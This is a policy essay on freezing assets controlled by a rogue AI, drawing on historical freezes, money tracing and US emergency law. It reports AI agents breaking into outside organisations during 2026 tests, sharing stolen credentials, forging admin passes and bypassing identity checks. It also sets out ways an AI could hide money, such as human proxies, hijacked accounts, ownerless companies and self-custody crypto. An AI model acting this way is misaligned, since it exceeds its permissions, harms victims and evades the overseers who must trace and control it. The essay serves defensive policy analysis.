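Europol asked the national offices that trace criminal assets how much they had frozen, and 21 gave figures. It averaged each office's yearly totals, dropped the highest and lowest averages, and got a mean of €96.3 million. That was about 0.018% of the average GDP of the countries that replied. The same share of the whole EU's GDP is €2.4 billion a year. Europol then divided this by €110 billion, the Italian research centre Transcrime's estimate of what illegal markets in the EU earn each year. Europol had confiscation figures from only 15 offices, and the same method gave €1.2 billion.

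Dropping the highest figure lowers the estimate considerably. In every year of the survey, the largest total from a single office was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. Including even the smallest of these totals would raise the frozen share above 4%. However, Europol wanted a conservative estimate, and the larger figures may also be misleading because some offices reported everything they held instead of what they froze that year.

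The estimate of criminal earnings is just as uncertain. If crime in the EU earned 3.6% of GDP, the UN's estimate for the world, the share frozen would be only about 0.5%. Courts usually confiscate property three to six years after the freeze, so Europol's two percentages describe different assets and don't show that criminals get half of their frozen money back.

The 3.6% comes from Pietschmann and Walker (2011), *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a study for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). It estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion to launder in 2009, meaning to pass through the financial system to hide its origin. American government data showed seizures of $3.1 billion in 38 countries, about 0.2% of that total, and more than 80% of the seized money was in North America. The authorities seized far more of the world's illicit drugs: over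 20% of the opiates and over 40% of the cocaine. Pietschmann and Walker mostly blame the low rate for money on governments not applying the rules they already have. Another likely reason is that a smuggler has to carry cocaine across a border, while a bank transfer looks much like millions of others.

Officials still quote shares of this size. In CND Blog's *CND Thematic Sessions on the implementation of all international drug policy commitments* (2021), a UNODC official cites the "less than 1%" figure a decade after the study. The EU recovers less than 2% of criminal assets a year, according to a Belgian government paper of December 2025 reported in Agence Europe's *Cross-border recovery of criminal assets*. EU justice ministers met in January 2026 to discuss the problem, and Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* gives a similar figure. These statements may not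 rest on a new count, since Europol's 1.1% is also less than 2%.

Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, has a more solid number for a smaller group of cases. Its *Asset recovery, freezing and confiscation* reports that authorities seized or froze nearly €1.2 billion in 2025 in 723 cross-border cases that the agency supported, an average of about €1.7 million per case.

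Even when the police have found the money, freezing it in another country can take time. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2026) says that EU states take between ten days and several months on average to carry out each other's freezing orders. For urgent requests, they have 48 hours to decide and another 48 to act. Seven states reported cases in which the property had disappeared or nobody could find it.

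These recovery rates include cases where the police never learned of the crime or could not prove who owned the money, and many where the criminal had already spent it. They therefore do not measure the odds of freezing an account that investigators have already found. But they show that most people who hide criminal money keep it, and that the 48% caught in the Russian case is a poor guide to hidden holdings. Some countries also let courts act against property without a known owner, but someone still has to find the property.

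### The American bank holiday of 1933

A blanket freeze restricts everyone's money in a class or a country, so the government doesn't need to know who owns it. Perhaps the most complete example is the American bank holiday of March 1933. Americans were withdrawing cash and gold from banks they distrusted, and most states had already closed their banks or limited withdrawals when Franklin Roosevelt became president on Saturday 4 March. At 1 a.m. on Monday he closed every bank in the country. He relied on a clause of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the forerunner of the 1977 act that American presidents now use for sanctions. Congress approved his action three days later.

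The Treasury soon made exceptions. Banks could give change, open safe-deposit boxes and pay out money for food, medicine and wages. Some towns and businesses printed their own temporary paper money. From 13 March, a week after the closure, the government let banks it judged sound reopen in stages. Several thousand stayed shut, and about 2,000 never reopened, so many of their depositors lost part of their savings.

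Roosevelt's 1933 bank holiday calmed the panic. By the end of March, people had returned about two-thirds of the cash they had hoarded. But the banks were already failing when Roosevelt closed them, and customers could hardly reach their money, so the closure took little away from them. If a government closed healthy banks to stop a hidden AI from paying its bills, it might start the kind of panic that Roosevelt was trying to end.

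Officials also used the closure to pressure people they had not yet identified. On 8 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would collect the names of everyone who had withdrawn gold since the start of February and did not return it within days. Crowds then queued to return their gold. The threat worked because the banks had records of who had taken the gold and the holders feared being listed.

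### Cyprus, 2013

In March 2013 Cyprus closed its banks for twelve days while it negotiated a rescue with other euro countries. Cash machines kept working, but with low daily limits. The government feared that depositors would empty the banks as soon as they reopened, so it limited moving money out of the country, the first such capital controls in the euro area.

At first, a bank customer in Cyprus could withdraw up to €300 a day. A business could pay up to €5,000 abroad without permission but needed documents for anything larger, and a committee reviewed the largest payments. Employers could pay wages if they showed documents, and parents could send a limited amount to children studying abroad. Cyprus relaxed the rules gradually and lifted the last of them in April 2015, about two years after the banks reopened.

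The economy shrank by about 6% in 2013. The controls cannot explain all of this, because the country's second-largest bank had failed and large depositors at the biggest one had lost almost half of their uninsured money. Press reports at the time said that money was still leaving during the closure through the two banks' London branches and a Russian subsidiary, all of which had stayed open.

A closure like this would stop an AI's bank payments along with everyone else's. But unless investigators found the AI's account during the closure, the AI could use it again when the banks reopened. Controls like those in Cyprus could last longer, because people could still buy food and companies could still pay staff. They would also require the AI to provide documents for large payments. This might expose a careless system, though one that can run a company could probably also write convincing invoices.

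### India cancels its banknotes

India tried to destroy hidden wealth without finding its owners. At about 8 p.m. on 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that the country's 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes made up 86% of the cash in circulation, according to *Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2018). Government hospitals, petrol stations and railway ticket offices could accept the old notes for a short time, and people had until 30 December to deposit them at a bank.

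The government expected that people with large sums of untaxed or criminal cash would not dare take it to a bank, so their notes would become worthless. India's attorney general told the Supreme Court that 4 to 5 trillion rupees, between a quarter and a third of the total, might never come back.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), finished checking the notes in its 2017–18 financial year. Of the 15.41 trillion rupees cancelled (about $230 billion), 15.31 trillion had returned, according to The Wire's *RBI Says 99.3% of Scrapped Money Returned to the Banking System*. NDTV puts the missing amount at 107 billion rupees (about $1.6 billion). Some of those notes were probably lost, damaged or abroad, so the measure probably destroyed less hidden wealth than that.

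One explanation is that people with hidden cash had others deposit it for them. Suppose a builder had 10 million rupees (about $150,000) in undeclared notes. Banks had to report anyone who deposited 250,000 rupees or more in savings accounts during those weeks. If the builder split the notes evenly among 41 relatives and employees, each would have slightly less than that to deposit, and none of their banks would have had to report the deposits. He could also pay his workers' wages months in advance, or sell the notes at a discount to a broker who had access to other people's accounts.

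People certainly did such things, but nobody knows on what scale. The clearest sign was in the basic bank accounts that India had opened for poor households, where the total balance rose from about 456 billion rupees to nearly 750 billion within a month. The increase equalled only about 2% of the cancelled notes, and some of it must have been poor families' own savings, which they too had to deposit. Other helpers may have used ordinary accounts, where such deposits are harder to notice.

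The 99.3% could also mean that there was little hidden cash to begin with. Indians who evade tax often put their money into land, gold or a business, which the cancellation did not touch. If hidden cash was only 5% of the notes, the measure stranded at most 14% of it. If it was 30%, as the government seems to have thought, the measure stranded about 2%. The number of returned notes does not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

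Some owners may have deposited undeclared cash under their own names and claimed that it was recent sales income, which would have put the money on record. NDTV reports that the tax authorities examined unusual deposits and, in their first review, found about 1.8 million people whose deposits did not match their tax records. India's policy may therefore have helped it learn about the owners of hidden cash more than it destroyed the cash itself, although a suspicious deposit is only the start of an investigation.

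The measure badly hurt people who had nothing to hide. New notes were scarce for months, and banks limited withdrawals. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared districts that received many new notes with districts that received few, using job surveys and satellite images of lights at night to estimate economic activity. They found that the cancellation reduced employment and output by about 2 percentage points in the last quarter of 2016. They consider this a lower bound, since a comparison between districts misses any damage that all districts suffered equally. The effect faded over the next few months.

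India's output in that quarter was around 38 trillion rupees, so a 2% loss comes to roughly 760 billion, about seven times the value of the notes that people never returned. The two sums are not fully comparable, because lost output is gone for good, while a worthless note mainly moves wealth from its holder to the state. The comparison also leaves out any tax the government later collected and the cost of printing money, which more than doubled.

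For an AI, the equivalent might be a rule that freezes every company account until a person comes to a branch and proves that they own the company. The AI would then need people to go to the bank for it. India's experience suggests that such people are not hard to find, given several weeks and a commission. But Indian holders could ask relatives, employees and neighbours, while an AI would have to recruit or deceive strangers. The bank would also know each person's name and face, and any of them could later talk to the police.

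### Everyone else's money

The harm from a blanket freeze depends on how much money it blocks for each dollar of the target's. Suppose an AI has $10 million somewhere in the American banking system, which holds roughly $18 trillion in deposits. Closing all the banks would block about $1.8 million of other people's money for every dollar of the AI's.

The economic cost would also be out of proportion to the AI's $10 million. The United States produces around $80 billion of goods and services a day. If closing the banks stopped 5% of that, each day would cost $4 billion, 400 times what the AI has. The share might well be higher, because far more wages and purchases go through bank accounts now than in 1933. No government could reasonably accept this cost unless it believed the AI was about to use the money for something catastrophic.

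Even a little information about the owner can greatly reduce how much of other people's money a freeze blocks. If investigators knew that the AI used company accounts opened in the past six months at three online banks, and those accounts held $2 billion in total, a freeze would block $199 of other people's money for each dollar of the AI's. That is still a lot, but the government could exempt wages and release each company's money once its owners proved who they were. It could also replace the freeze with a one-day delay on large payments to new recipients, which would give investigators time to look at the payments and do little harm to honest companies.

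### Freezing the victim's money

In a protective freeze, the government blocks a victim's assets so that an attacker cannot use them. The government knows who owns the money but doubts that the person giving instructions has the right to give them.

German troops entered Prague on 15 March 1939. Within days, the Czechoslovak central bank, under German pressure, ordered the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based bank for central banks, to transfer about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold held in London to Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order because it was in the proper form. Britain was already blocking Czechoslovak accounts, but this gold was in an account under the BIS's name.

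The United States acted faster a year later. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. The United States was still neutral, but the next day Roosevelt banned all dealings in Danish and Norwegian property in the United States without a Treasury licence. The ban applied from 8 April, the day before the invasion, so that it also covered any order the Germans had forced an owner to sign in the first hours. Roosevelt used the same 1917 act as in 1933, and in May Congress passed a resolution confirming that the president had this power.

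The American freeze order covered private citizens as well as the Norwegian and Danish governments, so a Norwegian shipping company needed a licence to use its own dollars. Denmark's government stayed in Copenhagen under German occupation, but its envoy in Washington, Henrik Kauffmann, refused to take its orders. The Americans kept recognising him and let him draw on blocked Danish money. A protective freeze therefore needs a trustworthy person who can still act for the victim.

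On 2 August 1990, within hours of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush issued one order freezing Iraqi government property and another freezing Kuwaiti government property to protect it. Britain and other countries also blocked Kuwaiti assets. Kuwait's rulers had escaped to Saudi Arabia, and foreign governments still recognised them, so American and British officials could license Kuwaiti institutions to keep managing their investments. The United States lifted its freeze on Kuwait in 1991, after the Iraqis had been driven out.

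### If an AI took over a company's accounts

A protective freeze would suit a company that lost control of its accounts to an AI. Suppose a manufacturer with 800 employees and $50 million at four banks lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. One weekend the directors find that the agent has changed the passwords and is sending money to companies they have never heard of. The directors only have to show the banks that they run the company and did not authorize the payments. They don't have to prove that an AI is responsible.

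The banks could block outgoing payments at the directors' request, as they do when a customer reports a stolen card, and no government would have to designate anyone. The banks could still pay wages using last month's list of employees and account numbers. This freeze would harm hardly anyone except the company that asked for it, and it might save most of the $50 million.

The main difficulty is knowing whom to believe. An AI with access to the company's email and recordings of its directors' voices could pose as a director and tell the banks that the alarm was false. It could also harm a company by asking a bank to freeze its accounts. Banks would therefore need to check requests without relying on the company's computers, for example by asking a director to come to a branch in person. A government order would be useful if the accounts were in several countries or if nobody could reach the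 directors.

A protective freeze also depends on a victim who notices the loss and wants to stop it. It would not work against money the AI had earned through its own companies, or if the real owner was profiting from what the AI did and kept quiet. Money that had already left the manufacturer's accounts would need a separate freeze at the receiving bank.

If an AI took over a bank's computer systems, the authorities could not safely send the freeze order to that bank, because the AI might control its records. Other banks and the central bank would have to refuse the bank's payments instead. This would cut depositors off from their money, so the authorities would need an emergency way to pay them, such as accounts at another bank with balances taken from the last reliable copy of the records.

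## Could money controlled by an AI be traced to it?

A bank can block a company's payments at the request of the company's directors without knowing who has taken over the accounts. But a government that wants to freeze everything a rogue AI owns has to know which accounts the AI controls. American authorities needed four years to connect Suleiman Kerimov to a trust in Delaware, even though he was a well-known businessman with official identity documents.

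Nobody seems to have traced money to an AI system acting on its own. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when AI developers found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and someone had to work out which system was responsible.

### Four links from a payment to a developer

Suppose a company in London pays $40,000 to a firm that rents out computing power, and the police suspect an AI made the payment. To trace the money to the AI, they have to establish four links.

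Investigators start by connecting the transaction to an account. The bank that received the money records the sending bank and the account number, and it will normally hand these over if the police have the right legal order. If the payment was in bitcoin, anyone can read the sending address on the public ledger.

The police then connect the account to whoever holds the passwords, devices or secret keys used to give it instructions. The bank has copies of the identity documents used to open the account and a log of each login. Telephone and email companies know who receives the security codes. These records often point to someone other than the person named on the account.

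The next step is to link the credentials to a running AI system. If the logins came from a rented server, the firm that owns the server knows who pays for it and may be able to copy its disk. But many companies use ordinary software to pay their bills, so a login from a server doesn't show that an AI chose to make the payment. The best evidence would be a transcript in which the model decides to pay, with a time that matches the bank's record. The developer probably has that transcript if the model runs on its computers, but it has none if someone downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines.

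The last link connects the system to its developer or its operator, the person or organisation that set it running. Developers and server firms have contracts and billing records for their customers. If somebody stole the model or copied it from a public website, knowing who developed it does little to identify who is running it now.

A freeze may not need all four links. If the $40,000 was stolen, a court can block the account without deciding whether the thief was human. The third link matters when the money is being frozen because an AI controls it. The fourth helps investigators find the rest of the AI's money, because the developer's transcripts may mention its other accounts.

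### How long attribution took in 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a break-in on 11–13 July 2026. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It had good evidence that an AI was responsible, but it did not know whose AI it was, which model the attacker had used, or whether that model ran on a developer's servers or was an open-weight one.

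The agents were OpenAI's, but at first OpenAI didn't know this either. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later a monitoring tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Both companies also found the name of the same OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in their investigations. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

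Each company had half of the evidence, and they had to talk to each other to put the halves together. A bank and a developer could match a payment in the same way if the account number appeared in both the bank's records and the developer's transcripts, but they would first need a reason to talk. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that on 4 July the agents overloaded an internal OpenAI server, and that the company then revoked stolen credentials and deleted messages the agents had left for one another.

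In Australia it took much longer. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Emails released to the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about a day and a half later, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent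 had been doing until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the break-in.

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three break-ins at outside organisations, the earliest in April. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, write that neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed, although *The State of AI* says that only two of the three victims were unaware.

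Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during tests run by the security firm Irregular. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents in September after a newspaper reported them, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had thought it did not need to tell the public. Irregular considered the cases at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a single problem, but Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) notes that the companies disclosed them separately, Google last.

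| Incident | Break-in | Developer knew | Time until the developer knew | Public knew of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start | 21 July |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 55 days | 24 September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Late July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 30 July |
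| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | End of July | 2 to 3 months | By 19 September |

In the Medicare case, up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia. A law requiring prompt reporting could remove most of those 29 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in October that the company would now notify victims immediately and was reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Shortening the 55 days would require developers to monitor running agents more closely.

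These delays are at best a rough guide to how long it would take to trace money, because nobody in these cases was looking for money. A bank that lost $10 million would start tracing it the same day. But the incidents were otherwise easy to attribute. The agents ran in tests that the developers had set up or ordered from a contractor, so the developers had logs and wanted to find the source. If an AI had copied itself to rented servers, its developer would have no such logs.

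### Which AI was it?

The Hugging Face attack also shows how hard it can be to tell which system did something, even with the logs. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They shared stolen credentials and gave one another tasks. About 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, they were running on two different models.

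On 19 July, agents running on yet another model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to give themselves administrator access to an internal server. That server's login records alone would have shown valid credentials. Such records show that someone had the key, but don't identify who.

OpenAI said it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it had to shut down one more version it had since identified. The company needed nine days to find every version on its own computers. Outside investigators looking for copies on other people's servers would probably need longer.

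If 1,200 copies of an AI knew the password to one bank account, the bank could block them all from using the money by freezing the account, without having to decide which copy owned it. Investigators would have more trouble finding other accounts, because each copy may have opened its own, and one copy's transcripts may not mention the accounts opened by the others.

### Whose name would be on the account?

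Money is simplest to trace when an AI agent spends from its user's or developer's account. The bank knows the customer, and the customer can cancel the agent's access. Such agents already handle real money and sometimes make mistakes with it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. The transfer was easy to attribute because the agent was known. If an agent secretly saved money in its user's account, investigators would have to separate its money from the user's, and the user could lose access to both during a freeze.

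An AI could also hijack an account, in which case the name on it would be real but would belong to a victim. OpenAI's agents used a stranger's storage account for four days in July, with credentials that someone had already exposed online. To the company that ran the storage service, the activity appeared to come from the account's real owner. Victims can help investigators by identifying payments they did not make, but they have to notice the hijacking first, and a retired person may check a savings account only once a year.

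The AI could also pay a person to open an account, or trick someone into doing so. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) counts recruiting human help among the warning signs that a system is acquiring resources without permission. The helper would pass the bank's identity check because the documents would be genuine. Evidence of the AI's role would be in its messages with the helper, who might not know that the employer was a machine.

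A North Korean scheme shows that false identities can keep working for years. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, helped North Korean computer workers use stolen identities to pose as Americans and take remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. The employers interviewed these workers and paid them every month, yet the scheme ran for about three years and brought in over $17 million before the authorities raided Chapman's home in October 2023. Investigators had a place to search because she kept the laptops that the employers had sent at her home. An AI that needs human helpers could be exposed through them in the same way.

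Identity checks slowed down one AI in 2026. In a test that accidentally had internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wanted to publish a malicious software package on a public website. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the model needed an email address, which required a phone number. It failed to get a free number, tried several ways of paying for one, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. A phone number would have led investigators to a telephone company's records, but one provider's looser rules removed that lead.

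### Companies with no human owner

A company could own the AI's money even if no human owned the company. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that US law already allowed this through the limited liability company, a common business form whose owners, called members, can largely write their own rules. A founder would sign an agreement that binds the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then give up membership. Under a model law that many states have adopted, a company with no members dissolves after 90 days, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override this rule. The software would then control the company's money without legally owning it.

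Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agreed in 2018 that this was possible and found it alarming. He thought such companies would appeal to criminals. States compete for the fees that companies pay to register, so he doubted they would close the loophole. He also pointed out that states did not generally make companies disclose who controlled them, so the authorities could not tell a company run by software from any other.

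Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disputed Bayern's reading of the law. Critics argue that the 90 days exist to let a company survive a short period without an owner, for example after its only member dies, and that a court would be unlikely to let a company use them to continue forever without one. No court seems to have decided the question.

The dispute may matter less for tracing money than it appears to. A company without members would struggle to open a bank account, since the bank needs a human name for its records. An AI would do better with an ordinary company whose papers name a willing or invented person. LoPucki's point about secrecy applies to that company too, and FinCEN's 2025 exemption for American companies strengthens it. Even so, someone has to file the papers and pay the fee, and a company that trades usually has tax records, suppliers and perhaps an accountant,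 all of which police can investigate.

An AI may also lose its owner without anyone planning it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the person responsible is already dead. They compare the system with a ship, which a court can arrest and sell when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The comparison works best for the system's money and servers, which have a location, and less well for its software, which can run in several places at once.

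### Cryptocurrency held by the AI itself

If an AI held cryptocurrency in self-custody, no bank would have a file on it. The ledger shows every payment but identifies the parties only by their addresses. Marino and Juels argue that an undetected rogue AI could trade alongside everyone else, and that observers might be unable to tell AI activity from human activity. They suggest looking for patterns typical of AI agents. An address that trades at all hours and reacts faster than a person probably belongs to software, but human traders have used such software for years.

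The ledger's records are also permanent. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. More than five years later, American agents seized about 94,000 of them, then worth $3.6 billion. They had traced the coins through thousands of transactions to accounts in the name of Ilya Lichtenstein, who later admitted the theft, and had found the keys to the coins in his online storage. An AI would also have to store its keys somewhere. If it kept them on a rented server, the server's owner could in principle copy them.

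Stolen money can keep moving after the thieves are identified. On 21 February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days later. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money but that less than 4% was frozen. The thieves were well known and the whole industry was watching the addresses, whereas an unknown AI that had earned its money legally would attract far less attention.

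The authorities did better when a company could block the coins. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tether and American law enforcement froze about $344 million in wallets linked to Iran's central bank. Tether issues a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep the value of a dollar, and can block addresses from using it. Once investigators have linked an address to a target, Tether can freeze the coins there without anyone having to find the key.

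Some agents run in sealed parts of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. Marino and Juels describe projects that put agents with their own cryptocurrency into such hardware. The hardware can issue a certificate showing which program is running inside, which could help with attribution. Investigators might then have unusually good proof that a particular program controlled the money, but still not know who started the program or be able to extract the key that controls the money.

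### Would identifiers and registries help?

Several groups want AI agents to carry identification. An agent would sign its requests with a secret key, and a website or bank would check the signature against a public list. A registry would also list the person or company responsible for the agent. If the Medicare website had received a signed request in June, Australian officials might have known whom to call that week.

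Card companies have begun to build such systems for shopping. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register before they can pay. Visa followed in October 2025 with a protocol that lets shops check whether an agent is on Visa's approved list. Google and a group of payment companies published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which the customer signs a record of what the agent may buy. Another standard, x402, lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. Enzer and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that such standards were multiplying rapidly.

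Governments have moved more slowly. In January 2026, Singapore issued voluntary guidance on AI agents that covers their identity and permissions. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards but does not regulate banks, asked for comments on how to identify agents. No financial regulator seems to require banks to record which AI agent made a payment.

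Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, even with a valid signature, current protocols can establish only that an agent exists and had technical permission to act. The protocols cannot establish who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act. They call this the "legal attribution gap". They propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified person or company, with legal rules that software checks at each action and a way to withdraw the agent's authority. They also want organisations to deal only with registered agents.

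The signature also can't show that the registered system is the one using the key. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a server's signing key and used it to forge administrator passes, which the server accepted. An AI that stole a registered agent's key could sign payments in that agent's name, and one that stole the registry's key could register itself.

A rogue AI also has little reason to register. If banks refused unregistered agents, it could pose as a human customer or find a human to act for it. A payment without an agent's signature looks like a payment from a person. A registry would therefore work much better if banks could also tell whether a customer is human, but the Chapman case suggests that remote checks are not reliable enough for this.

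Registration could still narrow the search. Suppose a payment company handles a million obviously automated payments a day, and registered agents make 990,000 of them. Its investigators could concentrate on the other 10,000. An AI that wanted to stay out of that group would have to make fewer payments, and make them more slowly, as a person would.

Developers could also attach the identifiers themselves at the point where an agent's traffic leaves their network, so that the agent would have no choice. But in the Anthropic tests, nobody knew the machines had internet access, so probably no one would have thought to label their traffic.

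### Traces in the real world, and mixed control

Large purchases probably give investigators their best chance of tracing money to an AI. If an AI rented 1,000 advanced chips at $2 an hour each, it would spend $48,000 a day, enough that the supplier's sales staff would want to meet the customer. The supplier would also have a contract, invoices and a record of what ran on the chips. Buying the chips instead would require a delivery address and someone to install them. The AI could divide its spending among fifty small suppliers, but it would then need fifty accounts, each with an email address and a means of payment, and a mistake with one account might expose others.

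Investigators can also misinterpret what they find. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of that month's attack. An outside server used in the attack carried the name of a well-known security test, but an unknown third party had set up and named the server. A government that froze accounts because of a similar label could freeze the wrong organisation's money.

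The hardest cases may be those in which a person and an AI share control. A trader might give an agent $50,000 and tell it to make as much as it can. Two years later, the agent might have $2 million in six accounts and have started to ignore some of his instructions, while the trader looks at only one of the accounts, twice a year. The bank would correctly say that the money belongs to the trader.

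Enzer and colleagues, writing about who is liable when an agent breaks sanctions, suggest asking who funded the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who controlled the step that approves each payment, who could have blocked it, and who benefited. The same questions would help here, but for the trader the answers conflict. He provided the first $50,000 and set the permissions, and he may still benefit, but the agent approves the payments and he may no longer be able to stop them. His money would have become the agent's gradually, perhaps without any transaction that marked the change.

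## Does the law allow governments to freeze what an AI controls?

If a trader's AI agent turns his $50,000 into $2 million and stops following his instructions, the $2 million is still legally his. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, by soniafpearson, points out that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today. Brensing (2026) writes in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that the law almost everywhere treats AI systems as tools. Anything an AI controls therefore belongs to a person, a company, a state or nobody.

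### Whose money is it?

Stolen money generally still belongs to the victim, or the victim has a claim to it. Money in a company's name belongs to the company, even if software makes all its decisions. It is harder to say who owns what an AI has earned by itself.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, uses old rules of property law to work out who owns an AI's output. The owner of a cow also owns its calf, and the owner of savings owns the interest. By the same reasoning, Fagan argues, if people can trace an AI to its creator, the creator should own what the AI produces. Fagan imagines a firm that builds an AI to find gaps between patents and tells it to make a profit. The AI secretly sets up a company and sells medical software. Fagan argues that the firm would own that company.

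If nobody can trace the AI to a creator, Fagan would usually give ownership to the first person who gains access to it and takes control. He suggests bounties where taking control costs more than the AI is worth. Fagan disputes the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI agents created by other agents without human instructions belong to no one. No court seems to have applied any of these ideas to a rogue AI.

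The rule that AIs own nothing can make a freeze easier, because the assets may belong to a person or company that can receive the order and may want to cooperate. If a developer owns what its escaped AI has earned, the developer can ask the bank to hold the account, and no government has to use sanctions.

But the owner may also be a victim. Suppose an AI gets into a pensioner's bank account, which holds $60,000 of her savings, and moves $400,000 through it. Freezing the account would keep the AI from using it, but would also leave her unable to pay her rent. Officials could not properly put her on a sanctions list, because she has done nothing that sanctions laws punish. They would have to list somebody else with an interest in the $400,000, and there may be nobody they can list.

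### Two foreign links in the American emergency law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American freezes, applies only if the threat comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States and a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property. Willett (2024) sets out both requirements in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court opinion.

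A freeze is easiest to justify legally when the AI is run from abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company with $5 million in New York loses control of an AI agent it started, and the agent breaks into American hospitals' computers. The president could freeze the money because the threat comes from abroad and a foreign company owns the money. An executive order from 2015 already covers anyone responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad. The company might argue that it was careless but not responsible for the attack, but the president could write a new order with broader criteria.

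The act is much harder to apply to an AI that escapes from an American company. Suppose the AI copies itself to rented servers in Ohio and earns $3 million through a Delaware company. Both the threat and the owner of the money are domestic. If the AI later moves to servers in Germany, the president could say the threat now comes from abroad, and courts rarely second-guess such findings. But the money would still belong to an American company.

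Officials would then look for a foreigner with a stake in the company, such as a lender or a partner, because the act does not seem to apply without one. Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2003 an appeals court upheld the freeze of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity in Texas, because the Palestinian group Hamas had an interest in its money. Another appeals court ruled in 2012 that the Treasury should have gotten a warrant before blocking the assets of a charity in Oregon, so the Constitution may slow a domestic freeze even when the act allows it. In June 2025 President Trump also limited parts of the 2015 cyber order to foreign persons.

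Suppose an AI steals $50 million from an American manufacturer. Before the money leaves the manufacturer's accounts, the firm can ask its banks to block payments. If the AI sends $20 million to a Hong Kong shell company's account in New York, the president could probably block that money because the shell company claims an interest in it. But the manufacturer would then need a Treasury licence to get its money back, so a court order would suit it better.

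Congress could close the gap for escaped American systems with a law like the North Korea sanctions law described in Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024). That law builds on the emergency act and lets the president name anyone involved in certain activities and block all their property, without a separate test for foreign interests. A law on rogue AI would still have to specify whom officials should name.

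The Treasury can fine an American company whose AI agent pays a wallet on the American sanctions list, even if no employee knew about the payment, as Enzer and colleagues explain. A rogue AI's customers would therefore have a reason to program their own agents to check the list.

### Code that nobody can own

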